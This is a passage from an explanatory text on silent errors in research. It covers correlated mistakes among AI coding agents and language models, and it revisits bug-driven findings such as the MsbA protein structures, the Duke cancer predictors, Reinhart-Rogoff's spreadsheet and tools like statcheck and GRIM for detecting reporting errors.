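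| | Independent failures | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 92.56% |
| Outputs differ | 9.50% | 4.87% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 2.56% |
| Chance that a matching answer is wrong | 0.28% | 2.70% |

If the two programs fail independently, a match between their outputs cuts the risk of error from 5% to about 0.3%. If the shared misreading causes some of the failures, a match cuts the risk only to 2.7%. The outputs also differ about half as often, which makes the programs look more reliable. A third program prone to the same misreading would reduce the chance that all are wrong from 2.56% to 2.50%, and adding more programs could not bring it below 2.5%.

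Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The example in the table corresponds to a correlation of just under one half.

### When AI agents write the versions

Writing a second version of a program used to double its cost, but an AI agent can write one cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed screening, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they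 had failed independently.

Geometry was again the main problem. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This error appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents, though none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

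Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a majority vote among three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-version failures. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same fault outvote a correct one.

Running one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 real bug reports from Python projects, running each model five times per report. On 19 of the 50 reports, GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and none passed the project's tests. The same happened with Llama 4 on 33. Mehta calls the repeated wrong patches nearly identical, which is a little strong. The code in GPT-5's failed patches had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of items two sets share divided by the number of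 distinct items across both) of 0.36 within a task and 0.05 between unrelated tasks, so the patches look more like rewordings of one mistake than copies. In one task, the right fix was to delete a conversion of the user's data, but Claude kept the conversion and added a warning. None of Claude's five runs solved the task, and GPT-5 misread the report in the same way.

The sets of tasks that GPT-5 and Llama 4 failed on every run have a Jaccard overlap of 0.49, or about 17 tasks in common. The overlap is real but less striking than it looks, because Llama 4 failed so often that chance alone would give 12 or 13. Two models can also fail the same task with different wrong patches.

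*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. In one collection, when two models were both wrong on a benchmark question, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. In another, they did so 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so agreement will not necessarily become more informative as models improve.

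Choosing a checker from another model family gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. In their formula, correlation accounts for about half of the shared errors, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong. A more accurate second model may therefore reduce shared errors more than a less similar one.

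*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) goes further and warns that agreement across families is not in itself evidence of correctness. In its test, four models all got six of the 46 shared questions wrong. The warning is too strong as a general rule, because even with the shared misreading in the table, a matching answer is safer than a single one.

### 164 human teams and 158 AI estimates

Analysts also choose their methods, so two correct programs can give different results. In the #fincap project, 164 human teams tested six hypotheses on the same 720 million trades in a European stock-index future. Each hypothesis was that some quantity, such as the market's efficiency, had not changed over time. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) later gave the same instructions to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

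The estimates reported by the AI runs and the humans had different distributions for five of the six hypotheses. For clients' share of trading volume, the medians were close, at −3.7% a year for the AI runs and −3.3% for the humans, but the middle half of the AI estimates covered 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the human estimates. For the share of client trades placed as market orders, the AI runs agreed less closely than the humans did, with the middle half of their estimates covering 4.1 points, compared with 0.8.

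Huang and colleagues then traced the choices in each analysis. For market efficiency, every AI run fitted a linear trend. Humans chose a linear trend 36% of the time and relative changes from one period to the next 58% of the time, a method no AI run used. Humans used daily figures 32% of the time, compared with 1% for AI runs. About a third of the human analyses removed or capped extreme values, but no AI run did. When Huang and colleagues recomputed the estimates from a standard set of these choices, the median change in efficiency was +3.5% a year for the AI runs and −4.8% for the humans.

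*AI "Errors"* defines errors as departures from the human results, a standard that Menkveld admits is debatable in a post of the same title. The paper calls one departure benevolent. According to its derivation, averaging daily relative changes and scaling the average up to a year gives too low a figure, and some of the recomputed human estimates fall below −100,000% a year. The AI runs avoided that combination, so their estimates don't include such extreme values. In this case the minority method was probably better.

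The same uniformity could hide a silent error. If the file had contained a few corrupt prices, agents that never adjust or remove extreme values would all have kept them and could still have agreed. The human results might have differed, giving someone a reason to check the data. Earlier OpenAI models made similar choices on market efficiency, and Huang and colleagues tested no other company's models, so the 158 estimates are much more like repeated work by one analyst than like the work of 158 teams.

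Matching results from several AI runs are good evidence against slips that vary from run to run, such as a mistyped index. They are little evidence against a misreading that the model repeats. If the codebook for the drug trial were missing and the agent wrongly assumed that 1 meant the drug, ten runs could all report that the drug keeps people out of hospital, and tests written by the same agent could rely on the same assumption. A disagreement is more useful, because it points to an error or a choice that somebody can examine. Agreement is stronger evidence when the runs use separate sources of information. For example, one could start from the raw hospital files and another from the pharmacy's record of who received the drug.

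## Published findings that turned out to be bugs, from 2006 on

A separate measurement exposed one of the best-known silent errors in biology. In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Switzerland published the structure of a bacterial transporter, a protein that moves substances across the cell membrane. Their structure conflicted with that of a related transporter, which Geoffrey Chang's laboratory in California had published five years earlier. Chang traced the conflict to a small program in his laboratory that had reversed a sign, and he retracted five papers.

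### Chang's protein structures

Chang's laboratory studied transporters that can make bacteria and tumours resistant to drugs by pumping them out. Its 2001 paper in *Science* gave the first structure of one of these transporters, MsbA. By 2005 the laboratory had published four more papers, on MsbA and a second transporter, EmrE. The five papers had 729 citations by the time of the retractions, according to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*.

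To find a structure, crystallographers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and record thousands of spots. Three whole numbers (h, k, l) identify each spot, and each spot has a partner at (−h, −k, −l) that is almost equally bright. If the crystal contains some heavy atoms, the partners differ slightly. This anomalous difference is

|F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|,

where F is an amplitude computed from the brightness. Its sign helps to distinguish the real structure from its mirror image. Chang's program gave each partner the other's value, so every difference kept its size but changed its sign.

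Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, worked out why the usual checks missed the error. The search for the heavy atoms always yields two mirror-image arrangements that fit the data equally well. The crystallographer tries both and keeps the one that gives a readable map of the protein. With the signs reversed, the wrong arrangement gives the readable map, which is a mirror image of the true one.

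Jeffrey then introduced the same error into data from two proteins with known structures. The standard quality statistics hardly changed, because they depend on the sizes of the differences and not on their signs. In high-resolution data the error would be easy to see, since the helices in proteins are right-handed and the map would show left-handed ones. But the first MsbA data had a resolution of only 4.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), at which the direction of the twist is very difficult to see.

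The free R factor measures how badly a model predicts diffraction spots held back from the fitting, and its high value for MsbA was a warning sign. Chang's group attributed the high value to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the structure at once. The free R factor fell by 7 percentage points, but the gap between the error on held-back spots and the error on fitted spots grew from 7 to 11 points, which is a sign of overfitting. Jeffrey thinks the group paid more attention to getting the free R factor into a publishable range than to checking the model against the map.

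Other researchers had not expected the structure. Biochemical experiments on related proteins pointed to a different arrangement, and Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". The structure was still welcomed as the first of its kind in a difficult field, and Chang said he did not question the software at the time. A blog post, *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions* (2007), quotes a report in *Science* in which David Clarke of the University of Toronto described trouble persuading journals to accept biochemical studies that contradicted Chang's structure. Clarke also sat on grant panels, where applicants whose early results disagreed with Chang's were "given a rough time".

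The error lasted five years, until Dawson and Locher had a clearer structure to compare with it. Chang's group published corrected structures in late 2007. In the mirror image of the wrong model, many helices are in roughly the right places, but the protein chain connects them differently.

Comparing the model with older work might not have exposed the error. Part of MsbA resembles a protein whose structure was already known, and in one of the two MsbA structures Jeffrey tested, that part of the wrong model matched the known protein about as well as the correct model does. This may be because its builders knew about the resemblance. *Structures of ABC transporters*, a later review, calls the work careless, but Jeffrey's account is more useful because it separates a simple mistake in a conversion program from the later choices that kept it hidden.

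### The Duke cancer-drug predictors

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for choosing chemotherapy. Laboratories had already tested the common cancer drugs on a standard panel of tumour cells. For each drug, the Duke group took the most sensitive and most resistant cells, picked the genes whose activity differed most between the two, and used those genes to predict whether a patient's tumour would respond. They reported success with seven drugs.

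Many doctors wanted the method to work, including some at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, examined it to help colleagues use it. They sent Duke their first questions on 8 November 2006 and their first report of errors two weeks later, according to the timeline in *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology* (Baggerly, 2025).

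One error was a shift by a single row. Coombes, Wang and Baggerly (2007), in *Microarrays*, reported that the published gene lists were wrong because each entry named the neighbour of the gene that the software had selected. Baggerly gives these examples, in which each code stands for a probe that measures one gene:

| Duke's published list | List from the reanalysis |
|---|---|
| 1881_at | 1882_g_at |
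| 31321_at | 31322_at |
| 31725_s_at | 31726_at |
| 32307_r_at | 32308_r_at |

A list of unfamiliar codes looks equally plausible before and after its entries are shifted. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, point out that doctors may have an intuition about how a single marker should behave, but nobody has one about a signature of 50 genes.

Baggerly and Coombes used raw data and published results to infer what the analysts must have done, a method they call forensic bioinformatics. For the drug cisplatin, they started with the genes the Duke group had named, which did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones. When they moved every gene down one row, two clear groups appeared. They then guessed which cell lines Duke had used, ran Duke's own software, and changed the status of one cell line at a time, keeping the change that made the software's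 gene list agree best with the shifted list. Matches rose from 30 to 36 and then to 41 of 45 genes, and the resulting picture was identical to the published one.

The other four genes did not come from the software. The Duke group had singled them out as interesting parts of the signature, and the biological roles of some of them could explain why it would work. The chips used in the study could not measure two of the four.

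A second error reversed the labels "sensitive" and "resistant". The file Duke posted for doxorubicin, also called adriamycin, had no row or column names. Baggerly and Coombes identified the cells by brute force, comparing the file's rows with those of the public cell data until all 8,958 matched perfectly. One cell line marked as sensitive was NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant". With the labels reversed, an otherwise accurate predictor would select the patients the drug would not help. Baggerly and Coombes found at least one reversal for every drug they could check in more than one source.

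Only 84 of the 122 samples in the patient data used to test the doxorubicin predictor were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. The journal published two corrections. After the second, Duke posted a new list of 95 samples that still contained 15 duplicates, six of them with contradictory labels.

Anyone who saw the intermediate numbers should have noticed that some of the mathematics was wrong. To predict the response to four drugs given together, the Duke group added the four separate probabilities of response and subtracted their product. If each drug has a 50% chance of working, this gives 4 × 0.5 − 0.5⁴ = 1.94, which cannot be a probability. If the drugs work independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. All the values from the formula were above 1, but the group rescaled them so that the largest became 1 and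 the smallest 0, which made them look like ordinary probabilities.

When Baggerly and Coombes applied the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance. Potti and Nevins responded to the first criticisms by calling the approach "reproducible and robust", and Duke began to use the predictors in clinical trials in 2007. Baggerly and Coombes learned of the trials in June 2009 and submitted their paper in September. A journal accepted it within two weeks, and Duke suspended the trials that autumn.

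During the investigation, Duke posted new data for 59 samples that it had used to validate the cisplatin predictor. Baggerly and Coombes found that 43 had the wrong sample label and the other 16 had mislabelled genes. They told Duke in November. In January 2010 Duke announced that its review had strengthened its confidence in the approach, and it restarted the trials. Baggerly later obtained the reviewers' report through a freedom of information request and found no mention of the November findings.

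The trials stopped for good only after *The Cancer Letter*, a newsletter, reported in July 2010 that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. By then 117 patients had enrolled. Forensic reanalysis had found serious errors within two weeks of the first questions, four years before the trials ended.

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) later concluded that some of this was deliberate and that Potti had altered data to make predictors look more accurate. He had reversed the response of 24 of 133 patients in a submitted manuscript about adriamycin, switched the outcome for 46 of 89 samples in a file for a colleague, and changed values in cisplatin data that he gave to the National Cancer Institute. A grant application stated that six of 33 patients had responded to another drug, but only four had enrolled and none had responded. The findings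 also list nine papers, all since retracted, that reported false data. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The official notice does not mention the one-row shift. The shift looks accidental, because it garbled the published lists without improving the predictions. It is harder to tell whether the labels were reversed deliberately, because the file would look the same either way. The case is good evidence that reanalysis from raw data can find such errors, but it is a poor guide to how often honest researchers make them.

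### Reinhart and Rogoff on debt and growth

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They grouped the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies by the ratio of public debt to gross domestic product (GDP) and averaged economic growth in each group. Growth averaged about 3 to 4% a year in the groups with debt below 90% of GDP and −0.1% in the group above 90%.

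It is unclear whether this figure surprised its authors, but politicians who wanted to cut public spending welcomed it. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, note that the figure was the only evidence on debt and growth cited in the budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed that year.

Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their historical data online, but not the exact series, years and methods used in the paper, and Herndon and colleagues could not reproduce the results. They asked for the working spreadsheet and received it on 4 April 2013. Eleven days later they posted a critique exposing an error that had been public for three years.

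The famous slip was in a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49. It left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, accepted the correction, which raised average growth above 90% debt by only about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the change in the critics' figures came from other sources:

| Public debt as a share of GDP | Published mean growth | Spreadsheet slip corrected | Herndon and colleagues |
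|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The last column of the table also includes years that the original left out, and it weights the countries differently. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged growth within each country, then averaged the countries. As the New Statesman explained, this meant that Britain's 19 years of high debt, with average growth of 2.4%, counted the same as New Zealand's single year, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. For these two countries alone, averaging by country gives (2.4 − 7.6)/2 = −2.6%, while averaging by year gives (19 × 2.4 − 7.6)/20 = +1.9%.

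The analysis left out New Zealand's figures for 1946 to 1949, when its debt was also above 90% and growth was +7.7, +11.9, −9.9 and +10.8%. That left New Zealand with only one year in the above-90% band, when growth was −7.6%. With the four missing years, its average would have been +2.6%. The exclusion and the weighting compounded each other, because the one remaining year got a whole country's weight.

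Weighting by country is a choice that economists can defend, because 19 years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. Leaving out New Zealand's years is closer to a silent error. In their errata, Reinhart and Rogoff describe restoring 1948 and 1949 as a coding correction. With their original growth series for New Zealand, this raises average growth above 90% debt from 0.3% to 1.0%, a larger change than restoring the five missing countries makes. If they also replace that series with one from New Zealand's historical statistics, the average is 2.0%, still with every country weighted equally.

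A weaker finding remained. In the critics' own figures, growth is still lower when debt is above 90% of GDP than when it is below, as Reinhart and Rogoff pointed out in a reply reproduced in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Reinhart and Rogoff respond to criticism*. Median growth above 90%, which is less sensitive to one extreme year than the mean, was 1.6% in the original and 1.9% after the spreadsheet correction, compared with 2.9% in the band below. The collapse in growth at 90% disappeared. Neither version can show whether debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt.

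The critics' working paper also contained errors. Retraction Watch's *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013) quotes two corrections to it, including one to a note that had listed only four of the five missing countries.

### Seven shorter cases

In 2013 the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues reported that two kinds of happiness have opposite effects on gene activity. People whose well-being came mainly from pleasure seemed to have more active inflammation genes, while a sense of purpose went with a healthier pattern. The result fitted the group's theory. But in the column that recorded whether each participant was white, coded 0 or 1, one person had a 4. The regression treated the column as a number, so it multiplied the estimated effect of being white by four for that person.

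Brown, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) explain in *More Questions than Answers* that they found the mistyped 4 by reanalysing the dataset and reported it in an earlier critique. Correcting it cut the estimated effect of pleasure from 8.0% to 3.6%. A follow-up paper by Fredrickson's group then used the uncorrected data in one figure and, apparently, the corrected data in its main analysis. Brown and colleagues also reran the analysis 76 times, leaving out a different participant each time. Even the corrected result depended on one man, who had given the most extreme answer to every question. Without him, the 3.6% became −8.8%.

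The next error was in software that many laboratories shared. Brain-imaging studies look for clusters of neighbouring points that respond to a task, and a program calculates how large a cluster must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) divided scans of 499 healthy people at rest into random groups and used three popular packages to compare them. The groups had no real differences, so any cluster the packages found was false. At one common setting, the packages found false clusters in up to 70% of comparisons, instead of the 5% researchers expected.

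The main cause was a wrong assumption about how the similarity between points decreases with distance. One package, AFNI, also had a 15-year-old bug that made its threshold too lenient. AFNI's developers fixed it in 2015, while the paper was in preparation. A false cluster looks like a discovery, so users had little reason to complain. Eklund and colleagues first wrote that their result cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, but they later withdrew that number, and Nichols estimated that the most serious problem affected about 3,500. Most of these studies will never have a corrected result, because the researchers did not archive the scans.

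A similar problem affected scripts that chemists had used since 2014 to work out the structure of molecules. The scripts predict how a molecule will respond in a magnetic field, and chemists compare the prediction with a measurement. The scripts read two sets of files and paired them by position, assuming that the computer would list both in a matching order. Not all operating systems did, so the same script could give different answers for the same files on different machines. In 2019 Yuheng Luo, a student at the University of Hawaii, got a different number when checking a colleague's calculation. The predictions differed by less than 1%, but that can be enough to favour the wrong structure. Sorting the file names fixed the scripts. By then, more than 150 papers had cited them, and readers can't tell which results in a paper were wrong unless the chemists recorded the operating system.

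In November 2018, *JAMA* published the trial described earlier, in which reversed codes affected the results of a support programme for patients with chronic lung disease. The programme seemed to halve admissions and emergency visits, as its designers had hoped, but correcting the labels reversed the result. The investigators reported the error themselves, and the journal retracted and replaced the paper eleven months after publication.

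The psychologist Julia Strand also reported her own mistake. In 2018 she and two colleagues published an experiment in which people listened to speech in noise. People responded faster to a second task when a circle on the screen changed with the loudness of the voice, which suggested that the circle made listening easier. Strand tried to build on the finding, but a follow-up experiment did not reproduce it. When she looked for the reason, she found a timing error in the program that ran the original experiment, which had made responses with the circle look faster than they were. The corrected paper, published in 2020, reported that the circle makes listening harder. Reanalyzing the data file could not easily have revealed the error, because the recorded times were already wrong.

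In the primate-genome study, Andrew Anderson and Adam Jones asked whether species with larger differences between males and females have more of the DNA sites at which male hormones act. To allow for the resemblance between related species, the calculation combines a table of species with their family tree. The code did not match the species names on the tree to those in the table, so it could attach one species' measurements to another's branch. Anderson and Jones reported the error to the journal in June 2023, 13 months after publication. According to the journal's *Retraction and replacement* notice (2023), the link with differences in canine tooth size remained, but the evidence for a link with testis size, which the original paper had also claimed, became weak.

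The most recent case also involves the most money. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), published in *Nature*, estimated that past emissions had already committed the world to an income loss of 19% by 2049. This was much larger than most earlier estimates, and central banks used it in their climate scenarios. Other economists reran the analysis with the original data and code, leaving out one country at a time. They reported in August 2025 that leaving out Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Uzbekistan's regional growth figures for the late 1990s contained implausible swings, which the model had attributed to the weather.

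Kotz and colleagues corrected the figures, and their estimate for 2049 fell from 19% to 17%. They had also changed the statistical model, so the difference does not measure the effect of the faulty data alone. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction.

### Who found the errors, and how

| Case | Mechanism | Who found or reported it | Practice |
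|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Program exchanged paired values and reversed a sign | Another laboratory | Separate measurement of a related protein |
| Cancer-drug predictors | Gene names one row off, labels reversed, samples duplicated | Statisticians who wanted to use the method | Forensic reanalysis from raw data |
| Debt and growth | Formula left out five countries | Outside economists | Recalculation with the original spreadsheet |
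| Well-being and genes | A 4 in a yes/no column | Critics of the study | Reanalysis of the dataset |
| Brain-imaging clusters | Wrong assumption, plus a bug in one package | Specialists in imaging methods | Running the software on data with no real effect |
| Chemistry scripts | File order depended on the operating system | A student who used the scripts | Repeating a calculation on another computer |
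| Lung-disease trial | Group codes reversed | The investigators | Re-examination of their own data preparation |
| Listening effort | Timing error in the experiment's program | The lead author | Follow-up experiment |
| Primate genomes | Species names not matched to the tree | The authors | Not stated |
| Climate damages | Faulty growth data for one country | Outside economists | Rerunning the analysis without one country at a time |

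Conflicting results led to three of these discoveries. Chang's structure did not match another laboratory's, Strand's follow-up contradicted her first experiment, and the chemistry script produced inconsistent results. The first two discoveries required new data. Only new data can catch an error made before the data file existed, as Strand's was, but collecting them is slow and expensive. A conflict alone also does not show which result is wrong. Higgins's group had biochemical evidence against Chang's structure for years but could not locate the fault.

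Outsiders who had the data or the code found the errors in the cancer-drug, debt, well-being and climate studies. They could point to a specific row, cell or country that both sides could inspect. Errors in smaller cases were found the same way. In *Retraction of the Research Article*, Legewie (2019) withdrew a paper on police violence and the health of Black infants after a reader found misclassified cases in data Legewie had shared. He then checked a larger sample, found more errors, and could not reproduce his original result.

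How easily outsiders could check a finding depended on what the original researchers had released. Herndon and colleagues had the public data but could not reproduce the published results without the working spreadsheet. Baggerly and Coombes had files without row or column names and had to identify thousands of rows by the values in them. Jeffrey could not get the source code of Chang's faulty program. Chang's laboratory had also deposited some of the protein structures with only one atom per amino acid, which made them much harder for others to judge. A file that shows each step from the raw data to the published number helps a checker more than a large data archive without one.

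Baggerly and Coombes began to write most of their own group's reports as documents that contain the code, so that rerunning the document recomputes every number. They also replaced codes such as 0 and 1 with the words "sensitive" and "resistant", and stopped keeping measurements and their labels in separate tables without a shared column to join them. These habits target the errors they had met most often. In one earlier case, somebody deleted one spreadsheet cell and moved the rest of the column up, which mislabelled about a third of the data. Baggerly and Coombes write that the changes improved reproducibility markedly, but they give no count of errors before and after.

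Sharing code does not guarantee that anyone checks it. The chemistry scripts with the file-order assumption had been public for five years before the error was found, and AFNI's users had access to its code for as long as the bug existed. Both errors were found when someone ran the program and had something to compare the output with.

Authors reported the errors in the lung-disease trial, the listening experiment and the primate study. Two other cases suggest how ordinary these discoveries can be. *When Words Hurt* (2020), a study of news coverage and mental health, was retracted after its authors found that they had merged the third wave of their data with the wrong participants. The corrected data no longer supported the findings, according to the retraction notice. Barry Hall withdrew a paper on evolutionary trees after a colleague noticed a discrepancy caused by a software bug. Hall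 had reported that a common measure of confidence in a tree is unrelated to the tree's accuracy, but he told The Scientist, in *PLoS journal retracts phylogenetics paper*, that "in fact there is a correlation".

In most of the ten cases in the table, the wrong result was more striking or more welcome than the corrected one. This doesn't show that bugs usually make results more striking or welcome, because a bug that hides a real effect often leaves the researcher with nothing to publish, and few people reanalyse a dull result. Hall's bug hid a correlation, but its absence was surprising enough to publish. Uneven checking would produce the same pattern, since authors who get a disappointing number are more likely to find the mistake before publication.

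The list also favours errors that were easy to expose or important enough for somebody to try. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper influenced budgets, the Duke predictors guided treatment, and Chang's structures hindered other researchers' work. The same mistake in a paper that nobody builds on could remain in the literature indefinitely. These cases therefore cannot show how common silent errors are, or what share of them any practice catches. Those estimates require checking papers chosen without regard to suspicion, or planting errors and counting how many a check finds.

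## Counting the errors in published research, from 2011 on

From about 2011, researchers began to check papers by the hundred or the thousand, instead of one suspicious paper at a time. They used four methods, which need different materials and reveal different errors:

| Method | What the checker needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating printed statistics | The text of the paper | Numbers that contradict each other | Wrong results whose numbers agree |
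| Scanning attached data files | The published files | Values that cannot belong in a column | Wrong values that look normal |
| Studying retractions | The notice, or the author's account | Errors that led to a retraction, and sometimes their causes | Errors that nobody found or admitted |
| Rerunning and reading the code | Data and code | Faults in the code, and differences between code and paper | Errors made before the shared data file existed |

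### Recalculating printed numbers

Psychology papers usually report a significance test in a short string such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". Here 2.0 is the test statistic and 28 is the degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. Together they determine the p-value, so a reader can recalculate it and check it against the reported one.

Statcheck is a free program that does this automatically. As Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, it converts an article to plain text and searches for results in the exact format of the American Psychological Association (APA). It then recalculates each p-value, normally assuming a two-sided test. If the printed value doesn't match, statcheck flags an inconsistency, or a gross inconsistency if the mismatch also moves the result across the 0.05 threshold.

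In the example above, a test statistic of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055, which contradicts "p < .05". But 2.0 may have been rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, and 2.05 gives a p-value of 0.0498, so Statcheck accepts the result. It would flag "F(2,56) = 1.203, p < .001", because the recalculated p-value is about 0.31. The reported p-value may still be right, since 1.203 could be a typo for 12.03.

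In 2016, Nicholas Brown and James Heathers introduced the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which checks averages of whole numbers. Suppose a paper reports that 30 people rated something from 1 to 7 and the mean was 4.25. The ratings would have to add up to 30 × 4.25 = 127.5, which is impossible with whole-number ratings. The nearest possible totals, 127 and 128, give means of 4.23 and 4.27.

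With 30 people, only 30 of every 100 two-decimal means are possible, so the test would expose about 70% of wrong means if the errors were random. With 90 people it would expose about 10%, and with 100 or more it could expose none. The test can also flag a correct mean, such as 4.25, if two of the 30 people skipped the question and the paper doesn't mention it. That mean is possible with 28 ratings, because they can add up to 119.

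Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts recalculated results from 281 psychology articles for *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals* (2011). About 18% of the results were incorrect. About 15% of the articles had at least one result that changed from significant to non-significant, or the reverse, when recalculated. The errors often matched the original researchers' expectations.

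Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. It could read about 258,000 results, from 16,695 of the articles. Of these results, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Because an article usually contains many tests, 49.6% of the articles had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% at least one gross inconsistency. The rates did not rise between 1985 and 2013. Seven earlier studies had found inconsistency rates between 4.3% and 14.3%. Bakker and Wicherts's study is listed among them with 11.9% instead of 18%, presumably because the inconsistencies were counted differently.

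Most of the gross inconsistencies were in results that papers reported as significant. They affected 1.56% of those results, compared with 0.97% of the results reported as non-significant. Because papers report far more significant results, this comes to roughly 3,100 errors among significant results and 500 among non-significant ones.

Statcheck cannot show whether these errors favoured the authors' hypotheses, because it has no information about what the hypotheses were, and authors sometimes hope for a non-significant result. The counts fit several explanations. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that some authors round p-values down on purpose, or fail to double-check results they expected. Alternatively, authors may make errors equally in both directions, and journals may be more likely to publish the ones that produce significance.

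### How far to trust statcheck

Estimates of statcheck's accuracy differ widely. Its developers reported in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) that it catches between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistent results, depending on the settings and assumptions. Using the developers' data, Schmidt put the figure at 52% in a later postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016).

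The two estimates seem to differ mainly in how they treat the results that statcheck could not read, which were 435 of the 1,120 in the data. Schmidt counts 29 correct flags and an estimated 27 misses, so statcheck caught 52% of the errors (29 of 56). The developers' lowest figure, 85.3%, equals 29 out of 34, which would mean that statcheck missed only five errors among the results it could read. The other 22 or so misses would be Schmidt's estimate for the unread results. The 52% figure is more useful for checking whether a whole paper is free of such errors.

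Statcheck also raised 19 false alarms, about 40% of its flags. One known cause is correction for multiple testing, which legitimately raises the p-value.

*statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) tested statcheck on 187 short strings. Statcheck skipped results with a semicolon before the p-value, square brackets around the degrees of freedom, or an effect size in the middle. It also misread some other statistics as chi-squared tests. Because statcheck skips whatever it cannot read, a report without flags may mean that it checked very little. Böschen, who wrote a competing program, concludes that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors. That conclusion is too broad for journals that enforce APA format, since Böschen concedes that statcheck's restriction to that format may matter less there.

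A more serious limit is that most silent errors produce numbers that agree with each other. When software calculates the test statistic and the p-value from the same faulty column, the two will match. The drug trial with swapped arms would report z = −2.31 and p = .021, and statcheck would find nothing wrong. Recalculation mainly catches mistakes people make when copying or rounding numbers for a manuscript. The finding that half of psychology articles contain an inconsistency is therefore not an estimate of how many contain faulty code.

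### Gene names that became dates

Some silent errors are visible in the files that authors publish with their papers. Microsoft Excel turns certain gene names into dates when it opens a text file, so MARCH1 becomes 1 March. It gives no warning, and a few dates are easy to overlook in a list of thousands of genes. A script can find them because no gene has a date as its name.

*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016) reports a search of 18 journals that found gene name errors in 704 of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files (19.6%). In *Gene name errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues found them in 3,436 of 11,117 papers (30.9%).

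The later search covered many more journals, and it also recognised dates that had turned into five-digit numbers, because Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900. The increase therefore does not mean that biologists had become more careless. In the later search, the share of affected papers stayed between 28% and 33% every year from 2014 to 2020, so the attention that the 2016 paper received had no visible effect.

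The script flagged 3,470 papers, and Abeysooriya and colleagues dismissed only 34 as false alarms after opening every file by hand. The script would have missed gene lists that run across a row instead of down a column.

The committee that names human genes has since renamed the most vulnerable ones (MARCH1 is now MARCHF1), but other names can still be turned into dates. In one paper, TAMM41 had apparently become "Jan-41", because the Finnish word for January is *tammikuu*. *Gene Updater* describes a tool for repairing these errors. It also reports a check of files that several journals published in June 2022, which found date errors in 28 of the 81 files that contained gene names.

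Some scientists argue that these errors hardly ever affect a paper's conclusions, which is plausible when a few names in a long list are wrong. Abeysooriya and colleagues worry more about what the errors imply, because if dates among gene names can go unnoticed in a spreadsheet, so can other mistakes that no script can detect.

### What authors and journals say about retractions

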